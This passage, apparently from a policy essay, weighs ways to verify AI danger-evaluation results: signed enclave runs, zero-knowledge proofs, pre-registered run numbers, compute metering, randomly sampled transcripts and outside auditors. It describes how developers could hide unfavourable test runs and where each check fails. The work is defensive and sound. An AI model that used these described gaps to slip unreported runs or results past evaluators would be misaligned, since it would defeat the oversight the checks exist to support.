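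| Enclave | This software ran on these files and produced this score | That the software and settings were suitable | The chip's manufacturer and the machine's physical security |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produce this result on this input | How anyone chose the input | The mathematics and the proof software |

None of these tools shows whether the prompts were good. If a tester writes a careless prompt and stops after 10 million tokens, an enclave will still produce a valid signature for the low score. It can also sign the result of a test run with a wrong setting. If Anthropic had run its "offline" cyber tests in an enclave, the signed hash might have matched a configuration that allowed internet access, and someone would still have had to read that configuration to notice the error.

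A proof about the tested model also doesn't show that customers get the same model. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, an enclave can also serve the model and sign each reply, which links the reply to the audited weights and their score. Offering this commercially would require a key-management system that *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) says doesn't yet exist for AI.

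A developer may have a good reason to run a danger test on a helpful-only version of the model it serves. The two versions' hashes won't match, so the developer needs to prove how the versions are related. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the step that certifies compression could also cover fine-tuning. An enclave could then take the released weights, train away the refusals with a published recipe and sign the hashes of both versions. Nobody seems to have tried this on a large model, but it would answer one of the hardest questions about helpful-only versions.

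### Runs that nobody reports

A developer could run a sealed test ten times, get ten valid signatures and publish the most reassuring result. The enclave has no record of the other nine runs, because it starts each time with empty memory. The developer could also run the test on an ordinary machine first, and make a sealed run only after getting a result it liked. *MemStrata* (2026), a report on an AI memory system, acknowledges that its hashes and signatures don't stop someone "selecting favorable outcomes outside the harness".

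A developer can use a signature to prove that one run happened. Proving that there were no others, which is the completeness problem, is harder because the developer would have to account for every machine that could have run the test.

The developer could register each planned run in advance, for example as "Larch 3, final run 2", and the enclave could be set to start only with an unused run number. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a similar rule for samples of data. Several independent servers each accept only one commitment under an agreed name, and the rule holds if at least one of the required servers is honest. Anyone relying on the result asks the servers directly which commitments they hold, so the developer can't discard an unfavorable sample and blame a crash. However, a real server failure also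 counts as a failed audit.

A registry can't detect a practice run outside the enclave, or a second set of runs under another name. Someone has to tie each name to an accountable company. Developers would also have to register their plans in advance, a practice that *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

**Metered computing.** An inspector could add up the computing a developer declares, compare it with what the developer's chips could have done, and ask about the difference. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to monitor chips for forbidden training runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests adding processors that issue verifiable receipts for the data each chip handles.

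Evaluations are probably too small for metering to catch. AISI and Irregular reported an average cost of about $10 per attempt, so a hidden test of 400 attempts would cost $4,000. If a developer's accounts for $10 million of computing balanced to within 1 per cent, the unexplained $100,000 could still cover 25 such tests. Even 1 per cent is optimistic, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, and gives an example in which actual use is 50 per cent above the declared figure. Metering would work better on a separate cluster reserved for evaluations, but the inspector would then have to trust that no tests ran anywhere else.

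**Random selection by an outsider.** Under Karamuk and colleagues' protocol, a developer would commit to the hashes of all its transcripts. A random number from a public network that issues one every three seconds would then determine which transcripts the developer must reveal. This would stop developers from redrawing their samples until they got a clean set, something the EU's Code of Practice doesn't rule out.

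The sample can come only from what the developer committed, so Karamuk and colleagues warn that it doesn't show that the developer left nothing out. An inspector could instead pick random hours on random machines and ask what was running. If a hidden test took up one machine-hour in 10,000, the inspector would need about 30,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. The machines' records would also have to be accurate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes devices that record random samples of the data entering and leaving each chip, but says they would probably be very difficult to install.

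The most practical remedy may be to have an outside evaluator hold the test prompts. In the Google pilot, code ran only after both parties approved it, and Google never saw the prompts, so it couldn't rehearse on them or repeat the test without the evaluator knowing. The evaluator can count the runs, but readers have to trust it to report them all. This doesn't help with tests the developer wrote, including many of those in system cards.

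### Build the proofs now, or send in auditors?

The best argument for starting now is that a developer can't backdate a commitment to a file. If it didn't record the hash of the checkpoint it tested last spring, no later technology can supply one from that date. Hashing is also fast. Karamuk and colleagues' software commits to 100,000 items in a fifth of a second. Enclaves take more work, but Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle had become the time people spent on legal agreements and code review, rather than the computing required. That time should fall with practice. Proofs could also catch honest mistakes, such as attaching a score to the wrong checkpoint, and they would let a developer answer a suspicious regulator without handing over its weights.

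Human auditors can deal with more of the problem sooner, because most known failures involved things that a signature doesn't cover. METR found a missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey by asking the company about it. Low scores on AI research tasks probably came from weak elicitation, and an enclave would have recorded those scores accurately anyway. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that better methods can't resolve a developer's conflict of interest, and calls for independent evaluators to judge whether a test's design supports the claim.

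If money and skilled people are short, auditors should take priority over zero-knowledge proofs of long agent tests. But developers can use both auditors and hashes. A developer could start this week by sending an outside body a daily hash of its register of runs. An auditor who arrived a year later could then check that nobody had rewritten the register, and spend the visit asking about runs that were never recorded in it.
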